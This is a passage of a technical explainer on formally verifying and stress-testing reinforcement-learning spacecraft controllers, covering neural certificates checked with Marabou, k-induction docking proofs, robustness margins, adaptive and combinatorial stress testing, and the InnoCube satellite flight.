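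A trained certificate may satisfy the conditions at every sampled state and still violate them at states in between. To rule this out, the team used Marabou, a program that verifies neural networks. Marabou takes the equations of both networks and of the spacecraft and searches for a state that breaks one of the conditions. If it finds one, the proof fails and that state is a counterexample. If it proves that no such state exists, the condition holds over the whole region.

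This is possible because each neuron in these networks computes $\max(0,z)$, where $z$ is a weighted sum of its inputs. The neuron is either off, with output 0, or on, with output $z$. For any given combination of on and off neurons, the whole calculation is linear, and standard methods can determine whether a violation exists. The third condition involves the policy once and the certificate twice (for the current and the next state), for a total of 160 neurons. In principle they have $2^{160}$ on–off combinations, far too many to examine separately, but the program rules out most of them in bulk. For example, if a neuron computes $\max(0,2x-1)$ and $x$ lies between 0 and 0.4, then $2x-1$ is always negative and the neuron is off throughout that range.

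The speed limit contains square roots, which are not linear. The teams replaced the true speed with a slightly larger approximation made of straight segments. In the k-induction study, which used 400 directions, the approximation is off by at most about 0.003%. Because the approximate limit is stricter than the real one, a proof for it also holds for the real one.

When Marabou finds a counterexample, the team adds nearby states to the training data, retrains the policy and certificate together, and verifies again. Retraining changes the policy, so simulation results for the original RL policy don't apply to the one that passes.

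### Filtering and chaining certificates

Two changes made the search for a certificate much easier. The first was filtering, in which the software assigns fixed values of −10 to states in the goal and 1.2 to states in the unsafe region without using the network. It can do this because both regions have simple definitions. The second condition then holds automatically, and the network only has to learn values for the remaining states.

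The other change was composition, which divides a large region among several policies. The first policy and its certificate cover a small square around the goal. A second policy, trained for a larger square, only has to bring the spacecraft into the states that the first certificate covers, where the first policy takes over. Further policies extend the region outwards. If every policy has a proof, so does the whole sequence. The flight software would need all the policies and would have to evaluate the certificates to determine when to switch.

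Mandal and colleagues made five attempts at each task, with a limit of 12 hours per attempt. The spacecraft always starts at rest, somewhere in a square that extends the stated distance from the target along each axis. It also counts as unsafe if it moves more than 1 m beyond that square. Times are averages over successful attempts.

| Starting square | Standard certificate | Filtered certificate | Chain of filtered certificates |
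|---|---|---|---|
| ±1 m | 1 of 5, 3.0 hours | 5 of 5, 1.4 hours | not needed |
| ±2 m | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, 1.9 hours | not needed |
| ±3 m | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5, 1.8 hours | 5 of 5, 2.6 hours (2 certificates) |
| ±4 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, 1.8 hours (2 certificates) |
| ±5 m | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5, 2.7 hours (3 certificates) |
| ±11 m | not attempted | not attempted | 5 of 5, 7.7 hours (5 certificates) |

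For a chain, the success count covers only the last certificate, and the time includes only the fastest attempt at each earlier stage. The chains for ±4 m, ±5 m and ±11 m in the table all begin with the ±3 m certificate, which failed in three of five attempts, so a team that ran its attempts one after another would need considerably longer than the listed time. The largest square proven with a chain has an area of 484 m², more than 13 times that of the largest proven with a single certificate.

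### Looking several steps ahead

In the second study, Mandal and colleagues used k-induction instead of training a certificate. A spacecraft that first has to brake and turn around doesn't get closer to the target at every step, so they asked whether at least one of two quantities falls within $k$ steps: the distance, measured as $|x|+|y|$, or the speed, measured as $|\dot{x}|+|\dot{y}|$. Speed can't fall below zero, so if this property holds in every state, the spacecraft must eventually begin to move closer. The verifier needs $k$ copies of the policy to look $k$ steps ahead, so the problem grows quickly as $k$ increases.

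The first attempt failed because the benchmark's original policy, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, produced counterexamples in many regions at every $k$ the team tried. In one counterexample, the spacecraft started less than a metre from the target, moved steadily away, and turned back only after many steps. The team then redesigned the policy to make it easier to verify. They reduced each layer to 20 neurons, started training runs 5 m from the target instead of 150 m, and rewarded reductions in $|x|+|y|$ rather than in straight-line distance. They also removed the spacecraft's speed and the current speed limit from the policy's inputs.

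With the new policy, the property held throughout a 50 m by 50 m square, for velocities up to 0.2 m/s along each axis. The team had to divide the square into 71 parts. Half took less than two seconds each to verify, but the slowest took 72 minutes, and the total was nearly four hours. The required $k$ ranged from 1 to 12. Parts near the target were the hardest, because the spacecraft makes its most complicated manoeuvres there.

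This result doesn't prove that the spacecraft docks. To prove that, the team would also have to show that a spacecraft moving towards the target keeps getting closer, which they left to future work. The argument also requires the property to hold in every state the spacecraft can reach, but the team checked only a limited box of states. At 25 m, the benchmark permits speeds up to 0.25 m/s, some of which are outside the checked range.

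The team also divided the state space into cells and tried to show that every path through the cells leads to the goal. They kept finding loops, even with smaller cells. A real spacecraft wouldn't necessarily follow such a loop, since each step may start from a different point in the cell than where the previous step ended. But the method can't rule out that it would, so it can't prove that the spacecraft always reaches the goal.

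### What the proof holds fixed

The certificate covers every starting position in its square. Most other operating conditions have a single value:

- The mass is exactly 12 kg, even though thrusters consume propellant.
- Each thruster delivers exactly the force the policy commands, without delay.
- The policy knows the position and velocity perfectly.
- The spacecraft can push along both axes at all times, whichever way it is facing.
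- No force acts on the spacecraft except its thrust and the two orbital terms.

A proof also depends on the equations in the verifier. As the time step shrinks to zero, the next velocity should approach the current velocity, but it doesn't in the formula printed in both papers. The error is probably only in the printed text. If the software had the same error, the proof wouldn't apply to the real spacecraft. Engineers therefore have to check the model against an independent simulator before relying on the proof.

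The gap between simulation and reality also affects proofs. In *SCoCaT*, Arora, Marsal I Castan and colleagues (2026) trained a docking policy that stayed within its limits 98.8% of the time in simulation. They then tested a policy trained by the same method on a laboratory platform that floats on air bearings. The policy reached its docking position in three of four runs but exceeded its turn-rate limit in 68% of time steps. The team attributes this mainly to the platform's thrusters, which can only be fully on or off and can switch only five times a second. A proof that assumed idealized thrusters would not have revealed this problem either.

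### How much change a certificate can tolerate

A certificate for one set of conditions can still hold in slightly different ones. Suppose that $V$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between two states, and that the real conditions shift the next state by at most $\delta$ from the model's prediction. Let $x'$ be the predicted next state and $\tilde{x}'$ the real one. Then

$$V(\tilde{x}')\;\leq\;V(x')+L\delta\;\leq\;V(x)-\varepsilon+L\delta$$

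$V$ still falls at every step as long as

$$L\delta<\varepsilon$$

Each step now lowers it by at least $\varepsilon-L\delta$, so the spacecraft may take longer but still reaches the goal and avoids the unsafe states. With $L=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\delta$ must stay below 0.005.

For a change of mass, $\delta$ follows from the equations of motion. Assume one-second time steps, and measure position in metres and velocity in metres per second. Full thrust for one second changes the velocity along each axis by $1/m$ and the position by $1/(2m)$. If the real mass is $m'$ and both thrusters fire at full strength, the shift is

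$$\delta=\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{1+\tfrac{1}{4}}\;\left|\frac{1}{m'}-\frac{1}{12}\right|\approx 1.58\,\left|\frac{1}{m'}-\frac{1}{12}\right|$$

It stays below 0.005 for masses between about 11.6 and 12.5 kg, or slightly less than 4% either way. The re-entry study varied the vehicle's mass by 20%. A thruster on one axis could lose about 5% of its force before the condition failed. The condition can also cover sensor errors, because a wrong measurement changes the command, which shifts the next state.

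The 2024 certificates have a much smaller margin. Mandal and colleagues verified a decrease of $\varepsilon=10^{-7}$. If $L$ were 2, the permitted change in mass would be about 5 milligrams. At 1 N, a thruster with an exhaust speed of 2 km/s uses half a gram of propellant per second, so the spacecraft would leave the guaranteed range within about a hundredth of a second of full thrust. The real margin may be larger, since $10^{-7}$ is a lower limit on the decrease. The training target was a decrease of $10^{-4}$ at the sampled states, and if that held everywhere, the permitted change would be around 5 grams. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the controller may still dock a spacecraft whose mass is outside the margin, but the proof would not cover it.

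The margin for error depends only on the ratio $\varepsilon/L$, so engineers can't widen it by multiplying $V$ by 100, which raises $L$ and $\varepsilon$ by the same factor. The ratio can never exceed the distance the state moves in its shortest step. In the line example, the shortest step is 0.175 m, at the edge of the goal, and $\varepsilon/L=0.0175/0.1$ is also 0.175 m, so that certificate is as tolerant as possible. If a spacecraft moves very slowly near its target, the proof can tolerate only a little error, however well the engineers choose $V$.

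A filtered certificate jumps to fixed values at the edges of the goal and the unsafe region, so no finite $L$ applies there. A shift smaller than $\delta$ could leave the spacecraft just outside the goal or just inside the unsafe region. For the argument to hold, engineers would have to verify the controller again with the goal shrunk by $\delta$ on every side and the unsafe region expanded by the same amount.

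### Treating mass as part of the state

Engineers can include the mass in the proof instead of hoping that one certificate holds across a range of masses. The state becomes $(x,y,\dot{x},\dot{y},m)$, and $m$ stays the same from one step to the next. The verifier then checks the three conditions for every mass in the chosen range. The policy doesn't need the mass as an input, but the certificate $V$ may depend on it because $V$ is used only in the proof. In a chain of policies, however, the certificates are also used to determine when to switch policies, so they would have to work without the mass as an input.

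One obstacle is that Marabou requires linear pieces, and the term $F/m$ is not linear when both thrust and mass vary. Engineers could divide the masses into narrow bands and prove each band separately for the same policy. With the tolerance from the example, six bands would cover 20% either way. Splitting a second condition, such as thruster strength, into six bands as well would produce 36 combinations. Eight conditions, as many as in the re-entry study, would produce about 1.7 million.

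*Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) describes the same growth for a method that checks a grid of points. If each variable runs from 0 to 1 and the check has precision $c$, the grid needs about $(L/c)^{d}$ points for $d$ variables. With $L/c=100$, the docking problem's four variables need 100 million points, and adding mass as a fifth raises that to 10 billion. A spacecraft that moves and turns in three dimensions has at least twelve state variables, so its grid would need at least $10^{24}$ points. Programs like Marabou avoid such grids, but their worst-case running time can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

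### The size of current docking controllers

Docking controllers in current research are much larger than the ones with proofs. *Massively GPU Accelerated Reinforcement Learning with Constraints for Autonomous Spacecraft Docking* (Arora, Lima and Olivares-Mendez, 2026), presented at an ESA conference, describes a policy for a small refuelling spacecraft. The policy has 75,273 parameters, about 134 times as many as one of the 2024 policies. It controls motion and rotation in three dimensions and must respect seventeen limits. For example, the spacecraft must approach within a cone that extends 30 degrees from its axis, and its closing speed must stay below a limit that depends on distance.

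The policy captured its target in 78.7 ± 21.1% of simulated episodes. The team compared it with a linear–quadratic regulator, a conventional controller that minimizes a weighted sum of squared errors and control effort. The regulator captured the target in every episode, but it broke at least one limit in 33.1% of time steps. Overall, the policy broke limits a third as often. Which controller is preferable depends on how much harm a violation would do. Leaving the approach cone briefly may be harmless, while exceeding the closing speed limit just before contact could damage both spacecraft.

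The abstract doesn't define the ±21.1, but it is most likely the standard deviation between separately trained networks. It can hardly be a statistical error from too few episodes, because at a success rate of 78.7%, a standard error of 21.1 points would correspond to only about four episodes, and the team simulated thousands of spacecraft in parallel. In *SCoCaT*, a paper from the same project with the same first author, Arora and colleagues state that their ± is the standard deviation over five training runs.

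If so, 78.7% is the average of several policies, and a mission would fly only one of them. In *SCoCaT*, four of the five policies for a small satellite reached and held the docking position in nearly every episode, while the fifth never reached it. If the conference result also comes from five runs, none of its policies can have failed completely, because that would have produced a standard deviation of at least 39 points. But some must have been considerably better than others, so the one chosen for flight would need its own test.

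A low capture rate can result from how a policy learns its limits. Both teams enforced limits in training by ending an episode with a probability that rises with the size of the violation, which makes the policy lose its future rewards when the episode ends. Arora and colleagues found that this method alone can teach a policy to hover just outside the docking position, where the reward is already high and the strictest limits don't yet apply. On the simulated satellite, such a policy stayed within its limits 97.1% of the time but never docked. Adding a separate reward for being in the docking position raised successful dockings to 61.3%, while the policy stayed within its limits 94.5% of the time. A policy trained without limits docked in 93.1% of episodes but stayed within the limits only 83.9% of the time.

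### Are proofs worth the effort?

Proofs for whole controllers will probably remain impractical. The largest docking proof covers two dimensions, a few metres and one spacecraft mass, and the teams had to shrink the policy and simplify its task to complete it. Henzinger and colleagues report similar limits for a three-dimensional satellite rendezvous with six state variables. Verifying a barrier certificate took 50 seconds with two layers of 8 neurons and 253 seconds with four layers. With eight layers of 16 neurons, the verifier had not finished after two hours. The certificates covered only safety and didn't show that the satellite would arrive. The project would also have to repeat the proof each time it retrained the controller.

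Proofs for parts of a controller are more realistic. Henzinger and colleagues check a certificate during flight, and only for the states that the satellite could reach in the next few seconds. Their method needs the limits on thrust but not the policy, so the policy can be of any size. With control steps of 0.1 seconds and predictions up to 20 seconds ahead, the check took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, though a flight computer would probably be slower. In a certificate known to be faulty, the method detected the fault from 5 of 323 starting points with predictions 4 seconds ahead, and from 181 with predictions 20 seconds ahead. If the check fails, a backup controller can take over, as described in the section on a US research satellite.

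Engineers can also prove that a set of states is safe and allow the policy any action that keeps the spacecraft within it. In *Learning Safety-Guaranteed, Non-Greedy Control Barrier Functions Using Reinforcement Learning*, Wijayatunga, Wallace and colleagues (2026) combine RL with barrier functions that account for the thrusters' limits. They aim to keep the safety guarantee without the excessive caution that wastes fuel.

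Verification software is useful even when it can't complete a proof, because finding one counterexample is often much faster than proving that none exist. Henzinger and colleagues' verifier rejected a faulty sixteen-layer certificate in six seconds, although it couldn't finish checking an eight-layer one. In the k-induction study, the counterexamples led the team to change the reward and the network, and the new policy flew more directly to its target.

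A project could therefore reserve proofs for small parts of the problem, such as a speed limiter, a backup controller or the last few metres of an approach, and rely on simulation for the policy as a whole. These proofs would still need margins for mass, thrust and sensor error. A safe set calculated for healthy thrusters, for instance, includes states from which a spacecraft with a weak thruster can't brake in time. Engineers would have to calculate the set for the weakest thruster in the operating envelope, which would leave the policy less room to manoeuvre.

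## Searching for the conditions that make a controller fail

The counterexamples in the docking studies came from verification software that needs the spacecraft's equations and works best with a small network. Stress testing looks for counterexamples in an ordinary simulator and works with a policy of any size. A search algorithm uses the results of earlier runs to choose the next ones, so it can find failures that random draws would almost never produce. But the number of runs without a failure then no longer gives a bound on the failure probability.

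Adaptive stress testing searches for harmful disturbances during a mission, such as a series of sensor errors. Combinatorial testing spreads a small number of tests across fixed conditions, such as mass and thruster strength.

### A second learner that controls the disturbances

In adaptive stress testing, the controller stays frozen while a second learning algorithm chooses the disturbances and tries to make it fail. Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020), in *Validation of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers through Adaptive Stress Testing*, state the goal as finding the disturbances $a_0,\dots,a_{t-1}$ that

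$$\text{maximize}\ \prod_{i=0}^{t-1}p(a_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad s_t\ \text{being a failure}$$

Here $s_t$ is the state after $t$ steps, and $p(a_i)$ is the likelihood that the environment would produce disturbance $a_i$ on its own. Multiplying the likelihoods assumes that the disturbances are independent. The simulator has to provide four functions:

- **Initialize** loads a chosen state.
- **Step** applies a disturbance and advances the simulation by one step.
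- **IsTerminal** reports whether the run is over.
- **IsFailure** reports whether the controller has failed.

None of these requires access to the network's parameters or the equations of motion. Real hardware usually can't jump back to an earlier state, so the method is best suited to software simulations.

The second learner receives the reward

$$R(s,a)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } s \text{ is a failure}\\ \log p(a) & \text{if the run continues}\\ -\alpha-\beta\,\text{Dist}(s) & \text{if the run ends without a failure}\end{cases}$$

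Adding the logarithms of likelihoods is equivalent to multiplying the likelihoods, so among sequences that end in failure, the most likely one earns the highest total reward. $\text{Dist}(s)$ measures how far the run was from a failure, which helps the learner improve before it has found one. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are very large, so any run that ends in failure scores higher than any run that doesn't.

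For normally distributed sensor errors, an error of $z$ standard deviations lowers the log-likelihood by $z^2/2$ compared with no error. Ten errors of one standard deviation lower it by 5 in total, while a single error of four standard deviations lowers it by 8. If both sequences make the controller fail, the one with ten small errors scores higher.

Julian and colleagues tried two learning algorithms, Monte Carlo tree search and deep Q-learning. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of disturbance sequences. It repeatedly follows a promising branch, adds a new disturbance, completes the run with a default rule and uses the result to update the scores along the branch. Deep Q-learning trains a neural network to predict the future reward of each disturbance. Deep Q-learning took 24 to 36 hours and the tree search took 1 to 6, but the trained network can choose disturbances from any starting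 state.

### Steering an aircraft off a taxiway

The 2020 study tested a controller for a simulated Cessna that taxis at 5 m/s. Once a second, a camera on the right wing takes a picture, which the software reduces to 8 by 16 grey pixels. A network with 32 neurons in its hidden layers estimates the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a simple formula converts these into a rudder command. The team trained the network on labelled images rather than by RL, but adaptive stress testing works the same way for both.

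The controller had done well in 400 random simulations under four cloud conditions, with starting positions up to 5 m off the centreline. After 20 seconds, the aircraft always stayed within about 1 m of the centreline. None of these runs included disturbed images, so they did not test how the controller would handle skid marks or puddles.

Choosing a change for each of the 128 pixels every second would have made the search too large, so the team had the second learner choose a single number, $\delta$. Its magnitude was the largest change allowed in any pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Marabou, the program used in the docking proofs, then calculated the pattern within that limit that changed the rudder command the most in the direction set by the sign of $\delta$. A run counted as a failure if the aircraft strayed more than 10 m from the centreline.

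| Disturbances to choose from | Largest $\delta$ | Steps to failure | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.027 | No failure found | – |
| 2 | 0.028 | 26 | −125.8 |
| 2 | 0.035 | 21 | −147.9 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 11 | −98.1 |
| 6 | 0.035 | 46 | −249.5 |

At 0.040, pushing the aircraft steadily to the left was enough to cause a failure. This no longer worked at 0.035, but the search found a less obvious failure in which the disturbances turned the aircraft right and then sharply left. When the search had six disturbances to choose from, it found a failure in which the aircraft swung back and forth across the centreline until it left the taxiway.

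The failures also had a recognizable cause. The disturbances darkened the thin lines at the taxiway's edges and had the largest effect when the aircraft crossed the centreline between two painted dashes. To check this, Julian and colleagues replayed the learned disturbances from different points along the taxiway. Aircraft that crossed between dashes reached the edge, and the others stayed on the taxiway. Designers can use this result to choose which images to add to the training data, which they could not do from a failure rate alone.

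### How likely the "most likely" failure is

The search returns the most likely failure it can find, which may not be the most likely one that exists. The six disturbances in the last row of the table include both of those in the third row, so the search could have found the 21-step failure. Instead, it found a 46-step failure with a much lower likelihood. Julian and colleagues explain that part of the search is spent on weak disturbances, which rarely lead to failure.

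The likelihood also depends on the disturbance model. The published values imply a standard deviation of 0.01 for $\delta$, so a disturbance of 0.028 is 2.8 standard deviations. If disturbances were independent, the chance of 26 in a row at least this large, each in the required direction, would be about 1 in $10^{67}$, so random testing would practically never find this failure.

But real disturbances often persist. A wet taxiway or a low Sun affects many images in a row, which makes a long series of similar errors much more likely than the model implies. A misaligned star camera on a spacecraft adds the same error to every reading. Engineers can simulate this by sampling the misalignment once at the start of the run and adding independent noise at each step.

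The taxiway model may also overstate the danger, because it scores a disturbance by its size alone. Noise would have to form almost exactly the worst pattern across 128 pixels to have the calculated effect. Before deciding how serious a failure is, a team has to ask whether anything in flight could produce the disturbance that caused it.

### Covering every pair of conditions

Combinatorial testing needs no learning algorithm. Engineers choose a few levels for each condition, such as low, middle and high, and select tests so that every pair of levels from two different conditions occurs together at least once. The main argument for the method is that studies of ordinary software have found that most errors depend on only a few parameter values. This is less certain for a learned controller, whose failures can build up over thousands of steps.

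The re-entry study varied eight conditions: the mass, three inertia factors, three rotations of the inertia tensor, and the flap bandwidth. With three levels each, they have $3^8=6{,}561$ full combinations but only 252 pairs of levels from two different conditions. Each test covers 28 of these pairs, and the following 15 tests cover all 252. Each test lists the conditions in the order above, with L, M and H for low, middle and high.

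| Tests | First four conditions | Last four conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | LLLL, LMMH, LHHM | Same as the first four |
| 4–6 | MLMM, MMHL, MHLH | Same as the first four |
| 7–9 | HLHH, HMLM, HHML | Same as the first four |
| 10–12 | LLLL, LLLL, MMMM | MMMM, HHHH, LLLL |
| 13–15 | MMMM, HHHH, HHHH | HHHH, LLLL, MMMM |

The first nine tests cover every pair of levels within each group and nearly every pair between the groups. Conditions in the same position in each group, such as mass and the first rotation, always have equal levels in those tests, so the last six tests supply the unequal pairs.

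A list of tests like this is called a covering array. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) notes that the smallest possible size is generally unknown, so researchers publish tables of the smallest arrays they have found. NIST's *Table for CA(4,k,6)* lists 3,007 tests for eight parameters with six levels each, enough to cover every combination of levels for any four parameters. Testing every combination of all eight parameters would take about 1.7 million tests.

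Covering arrays help most when each test takes a long time. In software, 60 uniform random draws from the three-level grid would miss fewer than one of the 252 pairs on average, and 60 simulations take little time. The difference between 15 and 60 tests matters more on a hardware test bench, where 15 real-time descents to comet 67P would take about a week.

### Failures that pairwise tests miss

**Combinations of three or more conditions** may never occur in the tests. The eight conditions have 1,512 triples of levels, and 15 tests can cover at most 840 of them. The tests could miss a failure that occurs only when the vehicle is heavy, the inertia tensor is rotated and the flaps are slow. NIST's *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* proposes measuring the proportion of combinations that any existing set of tests covers, so a team can also calculate what proportion its Monte Carlo runs miss.

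Values between the levels are also untested. The conventional re-entry controller became unstable when the flap bandwidth fell below 14 rad/s. Testing at 12, 21 and 30 rad/s would include a value in that region, but testing at 15, 22 and 30 rad/s would miss it. Since a learned policy can fail at an intermediate mass and succeed at both extremes, adding levels may be as important as covering more combinations.

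Failures that depend on chance require repeated runs. In the earlier landing example, the policy failed half the time when a fast-spinning asteroid coincided with a weak thruster. If the chosen levels fall within that region, a pairwise set includes the combination, but a single run of it has a 50% chance of missing the failure. Running each of 15 tests five times reduces the chance of missing the failure to at most about 3%, compared with 30% for 200 random runs.

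Tests cover the order and timing of events only if engineers include them as parameters. Suppose each of four reaction wheels can be healthy or have one of four faults, and the severity and starting time of the faults each have five levels. These six parameters have 15,625 combinations, and 25 tests can cover every pair of parameter values. However, those tests would average 3.2 faulty wheels each, so engineers couldn't tell which faults caused a failure. If they allow at most two faults at once, each test covers at most one of the 96 possible fault pairs, so covering them all takes at least 96 tests.

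Combinatorial tests therefore provide good evidence of how much of the input space has been covered, but no evidence of how often the controller would fail. Kuhn (2023), in *Assured Autonomy through Combinatorial Methods*, advocates basing assurance on this coverage. For a spacecraft, a coverage measure can complement a failure probability but not replace it, because all 15 tests count equally even if some of the combinations are a thousand times rarer than others.

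### Spacecraft applications in 2026

Behrendt, Mangel, Hobbs and Moeller combined the two methods in *Combinatorial and Adaptive Stress Testing for Spacecraft Runtime Assured Neural Network Control Systems*. The Aerospace Corporation's *Aerospace Sessions at 2026 ASCEND* (2026) lists the conference talk for 20 May. Hobbs and colleagues report that engineers used both methods on a textbook model of a Sun-avoiding satellite before moving to more detailed simulations and tests on the flight processor. They don't report the number of tests or the failures found, so the example shows that the methods can be used in a spacecraft project, but not how effective they were.

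The processor tests later exposed an error in how the software calculated attitude commands. Either the earlier tests had missed the error or it entered the software afterwards. A search can find errors only in the software and the model it runs, which is a reason to repeat the search on the flight version.

A runtime assured controller has an onboard check that can replace the policy's unsafe commands, so the search's results depend on what counts as a failure. If only a broken safety limit counts, a policy that constantly issues dangerous commands can pass because the check corrects every one. Counting every intervention as a failure exposes the policy's weaknesses but gives little information about the combined system. A team can run both searches and should include sensor errors among the disturbances, because a wrong measurement may cause errors in the policy and the check at the same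 time.

At NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), Ethvignot, Ono and Rieber have worked on search-based verification. In *Planetary Exploration 3.0*, Ono, Selva and colleagues (2026) describe the approach as simulation-based adversarial testing for adaptive mission scenarios. They expect that exhaustive testing will be infeasible for spacecraft that adapt to worlds no mission has visited, and that large simulation campaigns will produce more results than engineers can review. A search can help by pointing engineers to the runs that matter most.

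But a likely failure is hard to define for these same missions. For a flyby of Neptune's moon Triton, much of $p(a)$ would be guesswork. Ono and colleagues suggest that a slow-moving rover could test some of its abilities during the mission, but a flyby has to succeed the first time.

### When a search finds nothing

A failure found by the search is firm evidence about the simulated system, because engineers can replay the disturbances and a frozen network in a repeatable simulator will fail again in the same way. They still have to check that the failure occurs in a more detailed simulator, since an error in the simpler one may have caused it.

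A search that finds no failures is much harder to interpret. The upper bound of about $3/n$ on the failure probability after $n$ runs without a failure requires independent draws from $p(c)$, but a search chooses each run based on earlier ones. A search of 5,000 runs may keep testing similar conditions, so finding no failures doesn't show that the failure probability is below 0.06%.

The taxiway study also tried a random search with the same controller and the same limit of 0.035. At each step, the team replaced Marabou's calculation with the best of 5,000 random image patterns, which took about as much computing time. The aircraft never strayed more than 5 m from the centreline. On its own, this result would have been misleading, because the search using Marabou had found a weakness in the same controller.

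A team can learn more from a search that finds no failures if it first tests the search on controllers with known, rare failures. It could build 20 such controllers and count how many the search detects. If the search detects all 20, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is 14% for failures of that kind. Real failures may be harder to find than planted ones, so the miss rate for them could be higher.

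Estimating a failure probability requires a second stage. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023), a set of slides from NASA's Ames Research Center, uses the failures from adaptive stress testing to construct a new distribution $q$ that produces similar disturbances more often. New runs are drawn from $q$, and the importance-sampling formula from the section on asteroid landing corrects for the change. In theory, the best $q$ would produce only failures, each in proportion to its original probability. Every run would then have a weight equal to the overall failure probability, so one run would be enough. But constructing this $q$ requires already knowing the failure probability, so in practice $q$ is an approximation.

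The estimate will still be too low if the search overlooked a type of failure that $q$ rarely produces. Lipkis and Agogino want $q$ to preserve the variance of the original distribution, which reduces this risk. The team can also draw some runs from the original distribution. If the overlooked failure occurs in 0.5% of missions, 200 such runs have a 63% chance of including it.

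## From simulation to weightlessness: the InnoCube satellite and the Astrobee robot

Monte Carlo campaigns and search algorithms can find only the failures that their simulator can produce. Two flights in 2025 exposed RL controllers to conditions that their simulators had only partly modeled. On 27 May, the US Naval Research Laboratory (NRL) used an RL policy to steer Astrobee, a cube-shaped robot that flies inside the International Space Station. On 30 October, the University of Würzburg used an RL policy to turn InnoCube, a 4.2 kg satellite. Both teams had trained their policies entirely in simulation.

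In the University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025), the Würzburg team claims a world first for its satellite attitude controller. NRL claims the first RL control of a free-flying robot in space. The claims are compatible because NRL's concerns a robot in a pressurized cabin, not a satellite. An earlier European project, HOPAS, prepared a learned correction for the controller of ESA's OPS-SAT satellite, but its closed-loop tests were run only on the ground.

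### What the InnoCube policy trained on

InnoCube is a long, thin satellite that the University of Würzburg built with the Technical University of Berlin. It launched on 14 January 2025. It turns with three reaction wheels and also carries magnetorquers. Once a second, the policy receives 39 numbers, including the attitude error and the rate of turn now and one second earlier, and computes a torque for each wheel. The calculation takes 38 milliseconds on the satellite's 40 MHz microcontroller.

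The team's early work focused on inertia, because a light satellite with strong wheels easily turns too far. *Learning attitude control*, a 2023 simulation study by Djebko, Puppe and colleagues, drew each of the three moments of inertia from between 60% of the smallest nominal moment and 140% of the largest. The moment about InnoCube's long axis could therefore reach almost nine times its nominal value. About 40% of such draws are physically impossible because, as noted in the re-entry section, the largest moment cannot exceed the sum of the other two.

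In 10,000 simulated manoeuvres, the 2023 policy occasionally made the spacecraft swing back and forth around its target. A second round of training penalised turning near the target more heavily, which removed these outliers. It also lowered the average reward slightly, from 8,428 to 8,314, so choosing a policy by average reward would have favoured the one that oscillated.

For the flight, the team narrowed the inertia range and added other conditions:

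| Operating condition | Initial training | Retraining after launch |
|---|---|---|
| Moments of inertia | ±15% per axis | ±15% per axis |
| Gyroscope bias, constant during a manoeuvre | Standard deviation 0.014 to 0.098°/s, depending on the axis | Same |
| Error in cancelling the satellite's magnetism | ±10% per axis | ±25% per axis |
| Starting rate of turn | 0 | Up to 5°/s per axis |
| Starting wheel speed | 500 revolutions per minute (rpm) in either direction | 0 |

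The team measured the sensor errors on a ground copy of the satellite. It cooled the copy in a thermal-vacuum chamber, switched off the pumps and coolers because they would have disturbed the sensors, and recorded the readings as the copy warmed up. From the data for −3.6 to 15.6 °C, the temperature range in orbit, the team cut 60-second pieces to represent single manoeuvres. The spread of the pieces' averages gave the bias, and the scatter within each piece gave the noise. The team multiplied both by 1.2 as a margin, and the table includes this factor. A measured range is easier to defend than a guess, but this one covers only variation in the bias and assumes that calibration has already removed any constant offset.

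### What differed in orbit

Inertia, which the team had studied longest, caused no trouble. Its refined values differed from the design estimates by at most 2.5%. The surprises came from the satellite's magnetism, sensors, wheels and safety limits.

| Condition | In training | On the satellite | What dealt with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gyroscope bias | Standard deviation up to 0.098°/s | 0.761°/s on one axis | Calibration |
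| Magnetic moment left after cancellation | Up to 10%, later 25% | About 24% on one axis | Magnetorquers removed most of it; retraining covered the rest |
| Largest wheel acceleration | 336 rpm per second | 50, later 100 rpm per second | Clipping enforced the limit; the policy coped, then retrained with it |
| Wheel-speed reading | No unusual errors at low speed | Jumps of more than 150 rpm at low speed | The policy coped, with delays |
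| Wheel response | Immediate | No response for up to 20 s after switch-on, or for several seconds near zero speed | The policy coped, with delays |

The team found the gyroscope bias and the magnetic moment by fitting the equation of rotation to flight data. It searched for the values that minimized

$$\sum\left\|I\dot{\omega}+\omega\times(I\omega)-\mu\times B\right\|^{2},\qquad \omega=\omega_{\text{meas}}+b$$

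Here $\omega_{\text{meas}}$ is the measured rate of turn, $b$ the bias correction, $\mu$ the satellite's magnetic moment and $B$ the measured magnetic field. The first two terms give the torque required for the observed motion, and the last gives the torque magnetism would produce. To check the fit, the team switched on the magnetorquers one at a time and confirmed that the method recovered their known strength.

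The correction on one axis, 0.761°/s, is more than 50 times the standard deviation used in training for that axis. InnoCube has no star camera, and in these experiments it calculated its attitude by adding up the gyroscope's readings. Without the correction, this estimate would have drifted by about 46 degrees a minute, and even a perfectly trained policy would have turned the satellite to the wrong attitude.

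The satellite's magnetic moment, which measured 0.459 A·m² along one axis, makes it behave like a weak compass needle. In a field of 40 microtesla, typical at this altitude, this produces a torque of at most 0.000018 N·m. The wheels can easily resist this torque, but they have to keep speeding up to do so. At worst, one of them would reach its later speed limit of 1,500 rpm in about eight minutes.

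Magnetorquers can cancel the moment by producing an opposite one, but a single set supplies only about 0.35 A·m² per axis. The team had planned to use InnoCube's second set as well, but dropped the plan because it would have required running both of the satellite's redundant attitude computers at once, which the team considered unsafe. About 0.11 A·m² of the moment, or 24%, therefore remained uncancelled.

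*LeLaR*, the team's paper on the flight, counts this case as covered by the 25% range used in retraining, but the margin is thin. The magnetorquers' measured strength varied between 0.31 and 0.39 A·m², and 32% would remain at the lower value. The policy that flew in October had trained with an error of only 10%, so if the cancellation worked the same way then, the policy was already operating outside its training range.

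### The first manoeuvre

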